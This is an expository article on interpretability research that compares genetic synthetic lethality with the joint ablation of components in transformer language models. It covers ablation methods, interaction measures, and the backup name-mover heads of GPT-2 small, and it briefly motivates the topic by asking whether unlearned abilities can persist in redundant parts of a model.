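# Synthetic lethality in neural networks: joint removal of dispensable parts, and the return of removed abilities

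## Synthetic lethality in genetics and the removal of parts from a network

Two genes are synthetically lethal when a cell survives the loss of either one but dies when it loses both. Geneticists have known about this effect for about a century and use it to work out which genes can compensate for the loss of one another. Cancer researchers use it to choose drug targets. Researchers often judge how much a part of a trained neural network matters by switching it off and measuring how much worse the network performs. Many parts turn out to matter little when tested this way, but, as with genes, switching off two of them at once may still do harm.

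One question is whether trained networks contain parts that are dispensable individually but not jointly. The other, from safety work, is whether an ability removed from a network can return. Developers sometimes try to remove a hazardous ability from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. They call this unlearning. If the network has a second route to the same result, the ability may persist in a part they didn't change, and it may come back.

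### Why a cell survives the loss of one gene

Calvin Bridges noticed in 1922 that certain combinations of mutations killed fruit flies, and Theodosius Dobzhansky named the effect synthetic lethality in 1946, according to the review *Synthetic lethality in lung cancer and translation to clinical therapies*. *Synthetic lethal gene pairs* (2022), a survey of the experimental methods, describes a standard example involving two fruit-fly genes, Bar and glass. Flies survive a mutation in either gene alone but die early in development if both are mutated. Both genes code for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. Geneticists use the term synthetic sickness when losing both genes slows growth but doesn't kill.

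A pair is the smallest set that can be synthetically lethal. *Prediction of lethal and synthetically lethal knock-outs in regulatory networks* (Boldhaus, Greil and Klemm, 2011) defines a set of any size as synthetically lethal if losing all of it is lethal but losing any smaller part of it is not. Without the second condition, any set containing an essential gene would qualify.

The usual explanation for synthetic lethality is that organisms have parallel routes to the same function. More than 80% of yeast genes can be removed individually without killing the cell, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. When one of two parallel pathways fails, the other may compensate. But *Methodological approaches in application of synthetic lethality screening towards anticancer therapy* also lists a mechanism in which two mutations each weaken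 the same essential pathway and together stop it, so a lethal pair does not prove that a backup exists.

A harmless deletion also doesn't prove that a backup exists. *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation* estimates that redundancy can explain about 29% of the yeast gene deletions that have no apparent effect, with 17 points from duplicate genes and 12 from parallel pathways. The larger cause, according to the paper, is that many genes matter only under particular growth conditions. Two pairs of yeast genes in *Why are essential genes essential?* show the difference. Deleting BDF1 or BDF2 alone has no apparent effect, but deleting both kills the cell. Deleting both CYC1 and CYC7 blocks growth only when the yeast has to live on a carbon source it cannot ferment. Similarly, a part of a neural network that seems dispensable when tested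 on one kind of text may be needed for another.

### How often pairs turn out to be lethal

To screen yeast for synthetic lethality, geneticists cross a strain that lacks one "query" gene with a library of strains that each lack some other gene, then measure the colonies that the double mutants form. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* reports that an early large screen crossed 132 query genes with about 4,700 viable deletion strains and found nearly 4,000 synthetically sick or lethal interactions among about 1,000 genes. That is roughly 0.6% of the pairs. Most of the query genes had roles in cell structure, chromosome separation or DNA repair, so they were not a random sample.

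A later map covered more than 23 million double mutants. It contains about 550,000 negative interactions, according to *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7*, or about 2.4% of pairs. The term "negative" covers any double mutant that grows worse than expected, not only those that die, and the expectation is usually the product of the two single-mutant fitnesses, as Zhang (2017) explains in *Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide*.

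Pairs of duplicated genes are synthetically lethal much more often than unrelated pairs. Parrish (2023), in *Expanding cancer therapy options through genome-scale identification of synthetic lethal paralogs*, cites rates of 25% for duplicates in yeast and under 3% for unrelated pairs of human genes. Her own screen allows a better comparison, within humans. She disabled 1,030 pairs of human duplicates in lung and cervical cancer cells, and 122 pairs, about 12%, were synthetically lethal in at least one of the cell lines. That is at least four times the rate for unrelated pairs, and the gap is far wider using the rate of under 0.1% given in her non-technical summary. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, found that duplicates still overlapped substantially in function some 100 million years after the duplication.

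Ordinary neural network training has no step that copies a part, so the rate for duplicate genes is probably a poor guide to neural networks. The yeast data on genes without duplicates may be a better guide. About half the genes in yeast's synthetically lethal pairs have no duplicate, according to *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality*.

Lethal pairs also vary from one kind of cell to another. *Synthetic lethal gene pairs* describes a screen of 222,784 human gene pairs in which 1,678 were lethal in one leukaemia cell line, 454 in another, and only 128 in both. Similarly, removing a pair of components might be lethal in one trained network but harmless in another.

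### Synthetic rescue

The reverse of synthetic lethality is synthetic rescue, or synthetic viability, in which a second loss undoes the harm of the first. The cell dies if it loses only gene A but lives if it loses both A and B. Both relations occur in cancer treatment. Tumour cells that have lost BRCA1, a gene for repairing DNA, die when a drug blocks another repair protein, PARP, while healthy cells tolerate the drug. If the tumour cells then lose another gene, 53BP1, they can become viable again. *Exploring the genetic space of the DNA damage response for cancer therapy* therefore treats synthetic viability as a possible source of drug resistance.

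In a network, the counterpart would be a second removal that improves performance after a first has damaged it. This could happen if the first removal gave a later part misleading input, causing it to push the output towards a wrong answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

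$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer.

The attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, forms a weighted average of information from their streams, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles one token at a time. In the simplest MLPs, each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to get one number, its activation. A second weight matrix then converts the activations into a list of numbers as long as the stream.

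An output row of the MLP is one row of that second matrix. In the layout common software uses, a row holds the weights that feed one position in the stream, so setting the row to zero stops the MLP from adding anything at that position. Some authors transpose the matrix, so a row instead holds the weights from one neuron to every position in the stream.

Some models replace the MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons.

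A component is any part of a network that can be removed on its own, from a single neuron to a whole layer. In a transformer, each component adds its result to a running sum, so the rest of the network can keep computing when one is removed. Two attention heads may also add much the same information, which would make them the closest thing in a transformer to a pair of parallel pathways.

### Three ways to remove a component

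Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the network runs. Something has to take the place of the missing value, and researchers differ on what. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the component gave on some other input, drawn at random.

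All three delete what the component computed about the current input. They can also cause damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. The replacement value may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or it may clash with the rest of the stream and produce a state that never occurred in training. Harm from spoofing is weak evidence of how useful the component's information was.

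To measure this second effect, they used gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage, and called this optimal ablation. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because random values cannot do less damage on average than the best single value. They then tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right next word is "John". For the median component (an attention head or a whole MLP), optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

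On this task, most of the harm measured under zero ablation for a typical component comes from the replacement value. The choice of method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful one, which takes the replacement from a near-identical sentence with different names. The ranking of components under zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking under the careful method, against 0.825 for mean ablation. These results cover single components in one small model, but zeroing two components at once could plausibly disrupt later layers more than zeroing either alone, and a pair might look lethal for that reason. Any claim about joint removal therefore needs to state which kind of ablation was used.

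### What counts as death, and what the comparison leaves out

The counterpart of death in a network is worse performance, which researchers measure mainly in four ways. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a rise in loss from 3.0 to 5.3 raises perplexity from about 20 to about 200. Accuracy is the share of right answers. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing one, such as "John" minus "Mary" in the example above.

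The choice among them can create or abolish a lethal pair. Suppose the intact model has a margin of 4, and each of two ablations lowers it by 2.5. After either one, the margin is 1.5 and the model still prefers "John". After both, it is −1 and the model prefers "Mary". Measured by accuracy, the ablations are harmless alone and cause a failure together, even though their effects on the margin simply add up, with no interaction that makes the joint harm larger than the sum of the single harms. "Lethal" therefore has no meaning for a network without a stated measure and threshold.

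Boldhaus and colleagues also had to define lethality, because their networks were simulations of 20 on-off nodes. They picked a stable pattern of activity for each network and called a removal lethal if it made the pattern unstable. The share of direct targets that two nodes had in common predicted well whether removing both would be lethal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.896 in one set of sparse networks, against 0.915 for the best predictor possible from the wiring alone. In dense random networks, its score fell to 0.632. A transformer is closer to the dense case, because every component adds to a stream from which all later layers take their input, so its wiring alone probably won't be enough to identify the lethal pairs.

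The comparison with genetics is also limited because yeast has time to adapt before anyone measures it, and an ablated network does not. A yeast colony goes through many cell divisions first, and its cells can adjust the activity of their other genes. Li and Janson require everything except the ablated component to stay fixed. Later layers still compute from the altered stream, so their outputs may shift and offset some of the harm, but the weights do not change unless someone trains the network again. A joint ablation that ruins a model therefore shows that the model in its present state depends on those components, but not that it could not relearn the task without them. For a hazardous ability, whether the model could relearn it is the more pressing question, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

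## Why testing parts one at a time can miss a joint failure

Let d(A) be the harm from removing component A, and d(AB) the harm from removing A and B together. The interaction of the pair is

$$I(A,B) = d(AB) - d(A) - d(B).$$

An interaction is positive, or super-additive, when removing both parts together does more harm than the two single removals added together, and negative, or sub-additive, when it does less. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) applies this formula to pairs of neurons, and *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies it to an attention head and an MLP.

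### Parts in parallel, in series and near a threshold

In a toy model with two parts, a and b, each part has the value 1 when present and 0 when removed. If the parts work in parallel, the output is the larger of a and b. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. If they work in series, the output is a times b, so removing either one takes it to 0 and removing the other has no further effect.

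Joint failure can also occur without any interaction, as in the earlier example of two ablations that together turn the margin negative. The table below includes a similar case, where the intact margin is 2 and each removal lowers it by 1.2.

| Model | Harm of removing A | Harm of removing B | Harm of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, measured by output | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
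| Series, measured by output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Threshold, measured by margin | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Threshold, measured by wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The threshold model and the parallel model can't be told apart by counting wrong answers, but the threshold model requires no special relation between the parts for their joint removal to be lethal. Suppose the margin is 2 and ten parts each contribute 0.3. Removing any six leaves the answer correct, but removing any seven makes it wrong. All 120 possible sets of seven then meet the definition of a synthetically lethal set, although no part is a backup for any other.

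A negative interaction can arise when two parts work in series, but also when removing the second part undoes the harm of removing the first. In the dense random networks that Boldhaus and colleagues simulated, pairs of parts that were each lethal to remove alone but harmless to remove together were more common than synthetically lethal pairs.

### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for both positive and negative interactions. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, uses it for positive interactions, where either part can do the job. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for negative ones. In that paper's network, which was trained on gene activity in single cells, removing two features together had on average 0.74 times the summed effect of removing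 each alone.

Both uses make some sense. In the negative case, the two effects overlap, so the second removal has less left to damage. Parts in series also overlap in this sense, even though neither can replace the other. The terms "super-additive" and "sub-additive" avoid this confusion. A component is a backup only if removing it does more harm once another component is gone.

Both signs can occur within one small group of components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) tested the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is greater than 32. They measured the average logit of the endings greater than the starting year's last two digits, minus the average logit of the other endings. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average over prompts whose starting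 year ended in 01.

Earlier work had described these MLPs mostly as a chain, which predicts negative interactions. The first MLP's interactions with the next three were negative, ranging from −0.286 to −0.391. But the second and third interacted positively. The harm was 0.374 from removing the second alone, 0.517 from removing the third alone, and 1.107 from removing both, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate harms. The two partly compensate for each other, although removing either one alone still does measurable harm.

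### Sets of three or more

Testing every pair can also miss a joint failure. For example, three parts might run in parallel, each with a value of 1 when present and 0 when removed, with the output equal to the largest value. Removing any one or two parts leaves the output at 1, so every pair has an interaction of exactly zero. Removing all three takes the output to 0.

The Möbius expansion, a standard result in combinatorics, extends the interaction formula to sets of any size. It splits the harm of removing a set M into one term for each non-empty subset T:

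$$d(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, d(A)$$

where |T| is the number of parts in T and the harm of removing nothing is zero. For a single part, I is just its harm. For a pair, the expansion gives the formula above. For three parts it gives

$$I(A,B,C) = d(ABC) - d(AB) - d(AC) - d(BC) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C).$$

For three parallel parts, only the first term on the right is nonzero, so the three-way interaction is +1. But three parts in series also give +1, because 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The sign of a three-way interaction therefore cannot distinguish parallel parts from serial ones unless the pair terms are also known.

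Three-way terms occur in trained models. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed groups of attention heads from the circuit that completes sentences like the "Mary and John" example. The three-way residual was 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. Both were clearly above zero, but the size depended heavily on the replacement value, as does the harm from single removals.

### The choice of scale

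Whether two harms add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and two removals each raise its loss by exactly 1. Together they raise it by 2, so there is no interaction in loss. But perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it rises from 10 to 27 after one removal and to 74 after both. Each removal alone raises perplexity by 17, and both together raise it by 64, which is about 30 more than the sum and looks like an interaction.

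This happens with any two harmful removals whose effects on loss add up. If the perplexity starts at P and the removals raise the loss by x and y, the interaction measured in perplexity is

$$P\,(e^{x}-1)(e^{y}-1),$$

which is always positive. A super-additive rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of a backup. Comparing ratios solves the problem: each removal multiplies perplexity by 2.7, and both together multiply it by 2.7 twice. This is the product rule that geneticists use for fitness.

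Loss can mislead in the same way. In the threshold example, if the model chooses between only two answers, its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m. The loss starts at 0.13, rises to 0.37 after either part is removed, and reaches 0.91 after both are. The harm is 0.24 for each single removal and 0.79 for the joint removal, so the loss has an interaction of +0.30 even though the effects on the margin add.

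Measuring harm by accuracy can mislead in the other direction, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. If removing either of two parts lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, the separate drops add up to 120 points, but removing both parts can lower accuracy by at most 90 points. The pair will therefore look sub-additive however the parts interact.

### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

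Most methods for ranking components start from the intact model. They measure how active a component is, how sensitive the output is to small changes in it (the gradient), or how much harm removing it does. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that all three measurements can be identical for a backup and for a component that does nothing.

Their proof constructs a model with a primary part, a backup b and an irrelevant part n. Leaving out constants, its output is

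$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

where q is 1 while the primary part is present and 0 once it is gone. The activation of the backup, $a_b$, is 1 unless someone ablates it. The irrelevant part also has an activation of 1, but this does not enter the formula.

While the primary part is present, the second term is zero, so ablating b changes nothing. Ablating n also changes nothing. The gradient for b is 1 − q, which is zero, and the gradient for n is zero too. Any score computed from these results must therefore rank the two parts equally. Once the primary part is gone, the output is $a_b$. Ablating b then reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

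This proves that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces perfectly dormant backups. A real backup may have a small, detectable effect in the intact model. The result also covers only records of one component at a time, and comparing components with each other can work better. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how closely their activity tracked that of the primary heads, they found the known backups almost as well as with their own method.

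That method removes the primary set S first and then tests each remaining component u. The extra harm from removing u is

$$d(u \mid S) = d(S \cup \{u\}) - d(S).$$

Their second proposition states what this quantity contains:

$$d(u \mid S) = d(u) + \sum_{s \in S} I(u,s) + \sum_{\{s,s'\} \subseteq S} I(u,s,s') + \cdots$$

The proof is to expand both joint harms with the Möbius formula and subtract. Every interaction that does not involve u appears in both expansions and cancels, leaving the harm of removing u alone plus every interaction between u and members of S, whether in pairs, triples or larger sets. With three parallel parts, removing A and B and then testing C gives a harm of 1, all of it from the three-way term that pair tests miss.

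Gong and colleagues apply this algebra to the whole list of logits instead of a single harm. They measure how much removing each component changes the logits, first in the intact model and then after removing S, and rank components by the increase. The size of the change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over inputs. This score can be computed without knowing the right answers, so a high score shows that a component's influence has grown, but not that the influence is helpful. A component that pushes harder towards a wrong answer after S is removed would also score highly.

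The method has other limits. The researcher must already know a primary set. The interactions can cancel in the sum, so a small total does not prove that each one is small. The method can also miss backups that have backups of their own. If a primary part has two backups and either is enough, removing just one of them after the primary part is gone does no harm, so both score zero. To find them, the researcher would have to remove one of them along with the primary part, but could not tell from the scores which one to remove.

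### The interaction hidden in activation patching

Activation patching is a common way to measure a component's importance. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one, then copies one component's output from one run into the other. In noising, the researcher copies the corrupted output into the clean run and measures how much performance drops. In denoising, the researcher copies the clean output into the corrupted run and measures how much performance improves.

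Noising (corrupting one part of a working model) and denoising (restoring one part of a corrupted model) can give opposite results. When either of two parallel parts can produce the output alone, corrupting one does no harm, but restoring one to a corrupted model restores the whole output. Noising therefore underrates the part, giving it a score of 0 where denoising gives 1. The scores are reversed for two parts in series, where denoising underrates the part because restoring it has no effect while the other is still corrupted, even though corrupting either one destroys the output.

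Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the gap between the two scores is exactly an interaction. Let Y be the measured output, such as the margin. For a component M,

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{only M clean}} - Y_{\text{only M corrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

and the noising score equals the denoising score plus INT. This is an interaction between M and everything that bypasses it, namely the rest of the residual stream at that layer. Its sign is the reverse of I(A,B), because it describes the output and not the harm. A backup has a negative INT, so noising ranks it too low. For sets of components, they derived the same expansion as Gong and colleagues, in which pair interactions have the same sign as I(A,B).

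They also showed what limits the size of INT:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ is the same difference for everything that bypasses it. Ψ maps the residual stream at that layer to the measured output, and ∇²Ψ contains its second derivatives, which measure its curvature. The maximum is taken over the region between the four runs. If Ψ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs), it has no curvature and INT is zero. INT is also zero if the effects of the component and its bypass add for any other reason.

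The same argument applies to two heads in one layer. Neither takes the other's output as input, so they can interact only because the later steps are nonlinear. In a transformer, this nonlinearity comes from later attention, the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and the rescaling of the residual stream. It also comes from the measure, since Ψ includes the last step from logits to score, as in the apparent interaction in perplexity.

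The bound also implies that similar inputs produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On a grammar task where the corrupted sentence differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On sentences like the "Mary and John" example, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted version swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used other names throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with other names was only 0.15.

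A replacement value from a near-identical sentence, as in Li and Janson's more careful method, is less likely to cause spoofing. But it also removes less of what the component was doing, so a backup may have nothing to compensate for.

Artificial test models can hide the problem. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use its models to check methods for finding circuits because they know the right circuit in advance. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these programs and still miss backups in a trained language model.

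### The cost of testing every combination

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues report that removing all 144 heads one at a time took a total of 2.9 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that rate, testing all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes, and testing all the triples would take under three hours.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Removing each head once took three minutes, so testing all the pairs would take about a day, and all the triples about a year. Even GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs, which form about 680 million pairs, so a search for lethal sets of four neurons needs some way to narrow the candidates.

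Removing a known primary set first takes much less compute, because it tests only which components matter once that set is gone. The method of Gong and colleagues needs two runs for each candidate and two more for reference, which took six seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking components by the harm each causes when removed alone, then testing only the top ones together, also takes little compute, but it would discard dormant backups at the start.

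### Networks with planted pairs

Researchers can check these ideas on artificial systems in which they have planted the backups themselves. Gong and colleagues simulated 100 backups and 100 inert units. The backups were almost inactive at first, but their average activity rose from about 0.04 to about 0.42 after four primary units were removed. They tested how well a score ranked backups above inert units, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

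Two scores from the intact system reached 0.42 and 0.51, while the increase in effect after the removal reached 0.90. With more measurement noise, that last score fell to 0.63, so its advantage depends on measuring small effects accurately. The simulation confirms the reasoning behind the first proposition, but the researchers specified that its backups would become active, so it is not evidence about how often trained networks contain such backups.

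Tomaszewski built small networks of 24 components. Each network contained three redundant pairs, in which either member was enough, and three complementary pairs, in which both were necessary. Some of the other components were critical alone, and some did nothing. He measured harm as the average squared change in the output probability, and checked that each network met preset conditions for every planted role. He then trained a predictor on all 24 single removals, 56 of the 276 possible pair removals, and eight tests of substituting one component for another, and tested whether it could identify the planted pairs.

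Over 20 networks, the predictor scored 0.541 for finding redundant pairs, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Adding up single harms scored 0.011, the same as random guessing, since only three of the 276 pairs in each network (1.1%) were redundant. It could hardly have scored higher, because it predicts an interaction of zero for every pair. The predictor also got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18.3% of complementary pairs, so its success with parallel parts did not carry over to serial ones.

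His measure of harm also introduces a bias because it squares the shift in output probability. If the shifts from two removals add, squaring their sum creates an extra term equal to twice their product. Removals that shift the output in the same direction then look super-additive, and those that shift it in opposite directions look sub-additive. The effect is small when the shifts are small, and it does not explain the results for the planted redundant pairs, whose members do little harm when removed alone.

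Most pairs of parts in these networks barely interacted, so on the pairs Tomaszewski had held back, adding up the harm from each single removal predicted the harm from removing both parts better than the trained predictor did. The average error was 0.004 for adding and 0.027 for the predictor. On the held-back pairs that he had planted to interact, adding did worse, with an error of 0.054 against the predictor's 0.028. An additive rule can therefore have a low average error and still make large errors on the few pairs that fail together.

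## Experiments on known circuits and their backup heads

The best-documented backups in a trained language model are attention heads in GPT-2 small. They belong to a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out one identified behaviour. This circuit completes sentences like the earlier "Mary and John" example, which ends "Mary gave the apple to". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because the missing word, "John", is the indirect object of "gave". Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and found the backups by removing whole groups of heads as well as single ones.

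### How GPT-2 small chooses the name

The right answer is the name that occurs only once. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads:

- Nine early heads detect that a name has occurred before.
- Four "S-inhibition" heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, which steers later heads away from the repeated name.
- Three name movers attend to the other name and raise its logit.
- Two negative name movers lower that logit.
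- Eight backup name movers do little in the intact model and more once the three name movers are gone.

The negative heads look odd because they make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2024) later found that one of them lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so its effect depends on the output of earlier heads.

The strongest name mover looks almost dispensable when tested alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a second sentence with other names as the corrupted input. They found that noising this head lowers the margin by only 0.294 on average, while denoising it (restoring it alone in the corrupted run) raises the margin by 2.575.

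### Removing the name movers and their backups together

Gong and colleagues measured the joint harm directly. The intact model had a margin of 2.57 between the right name and the repeated one, and they set groups of heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single harms | Harm of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

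Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much harm as the single removals added together. The extra harm comes from the interaction between the two groups, because within each group the joint harm is slightly smaller than the sum of the single harms. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The choice of scale is unlikely to explain the extra harm, because a random set of the same size was roughly additive and the margin is not an exponential measure like perplexity.

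The effect is clearly super-additive, but about half the average margin survived, and the model still got 71.4% of the prompts right. Because the average margin stayed positive, the eleven heads are not a synthetically lethal set by that criterion. The damaged model also behaved much as before on unrelated text. Its KL divergence from the intact model, a measure of how far apart their predicted probabilities are, was 0.09, compared with 0.24 when the researchers removed the name movers with eight random heads instead.

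The eight backup heads also account for only about half of the compensation by heads. Gong and colleagues calculated how much each head's output adds directly to the margin, ignoring its effects on later layers. Removing the name movers took away the 2.52 they added in the intact model. The backups' total then rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the total for the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. Some of that second gain may come from heads that stop lowering the margin, such as the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

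### Finding the backups without knowing where they are

Gong and colleagues tested their ranking method on GPT-2 small, using the three name movers as the known primary set. They removed heads by setting them to zero and ran the test on 96 prompts. They ranked the other 141 heads by how much more removing each one changed the logits when the name movers were also removed.

The ranking scored 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them from the intact model scored 0.603, and ranking them by the effect of removing them once the name movers were gone scored 0.758. The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present, and a ranking based only on the damaged model also places those heads near the top.

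The best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model uses gradients, and it scored 0.665. Other measurements of the intact model did much better. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their outputs tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, but this requires knowing what name movers do. Researchers can therefore find these backups without removing anything, but not with the usual measures of importance.

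Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups, and the top 20 contained about six of the eight known backups. The other four top-ranked heads may be false positives, or backups that Wang and colleagues did not list.

The test is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by how their direct effects changed after the name movers were removed, and Gong and colleagues' method looks for a similar change. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything, choosing five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but add little to the margin in the intact model. Their ranking scored 0.983 on this list, against 0.444 for single removals. Three of the five heads were also on the original list, but the second test still makes it less likely that the result only reflects how the original labels were made.

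All eight backups are in late layers, but the method does more than rank late heads highly. When the researchers ranked only the heads in the last three layers, the method scored 0.909, against 0.691 for single removals.

The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them lowered the margin and moved the logits. When they used each of these as the primary set, the ranking scored about 0.40 on new prompts, which is worse than chance.

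### Freezing the backups

A high rank doesn't prove that a head compensates for the name movers, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This keeps each backup's ordinary contribution and prevents only its response to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response compensates for part of the damage.

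Freezing the top eight heads from their own ranking caused a loss of 0.90, and freezing eight random heads caused a loss of 0.27, although the random result varied widely. But freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the gradient score caused a loss of 1.36, even though none was a known backup. Freezing the top eight from another ranking, which repeatedly placed a negative head among them, caused a loss of 1.62. A frozen negative head would keep suppressing the answer at full strength, which may explain part of that loss. A large loss from freezing therefore shows that a group of heads changes its behaviour in a useful way, but not that the heads are backups.

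Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with the top eight heads and compared the result with removing the known backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average, against 1.24 when the eight heads were random. This is a modest improvement on chance in a model whose intact margin is 2.57, though they describe the match as close. The match was better when they compared the full predicted probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

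### Other tasks and larger models

No other model has a comparable list of known backups. Gong and colleagues used a different task for eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A model can predict the second copy by finding where the current token occurred before and looking at what came next. The heads that do this are called induction heads.

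For each model, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by their method. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much harm as removing the same four with ten random heads. Choosing the ten heads by a gradient score from the intact model worked about as well, doing 6.86 times as much harm as the random choice when averaged across model families, against 6.70 for their method. The experiment shows that the method finds heads that matter to the task, but not that those heads were dormant, since a score computed without the damaged model found heads whose removal did as much harm.

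They also tested whether the growth in a head's effect predicts how much harm freezing that head does, using four kinds of primary head and three prompt formats for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. Outside the one circuit with known labels, growth therefore only weakly predicts which heads do the repairing.

### Removing every head does less harm than removing the circuit

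Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed much larger groups of heads from GPT-2 small, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence containing three names, none repeated. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and had the smaller effect on 860 of the pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Replacing them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is present but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, so the interaction between the two groups is −2.52. This resembles synthetic rescue in genetics, where a second loss undoes some of the harm of the first. Replacing all the heads still does great harm, however.

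One possible reason is that heads outside the circuit build on its output, and pass misleading information to later layers when that output comes from another sentence. Replacing only the circuit's outputs also mixes information from two sentences, which may contribute to the harm. When all 144 heads take their outputs from the same second sentence, those outputs are consistent with each other. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but they show that removing a larger set need not cause more harm. A search that stops at the first harmless large set could therefore miss a smaller harmful set inside it.

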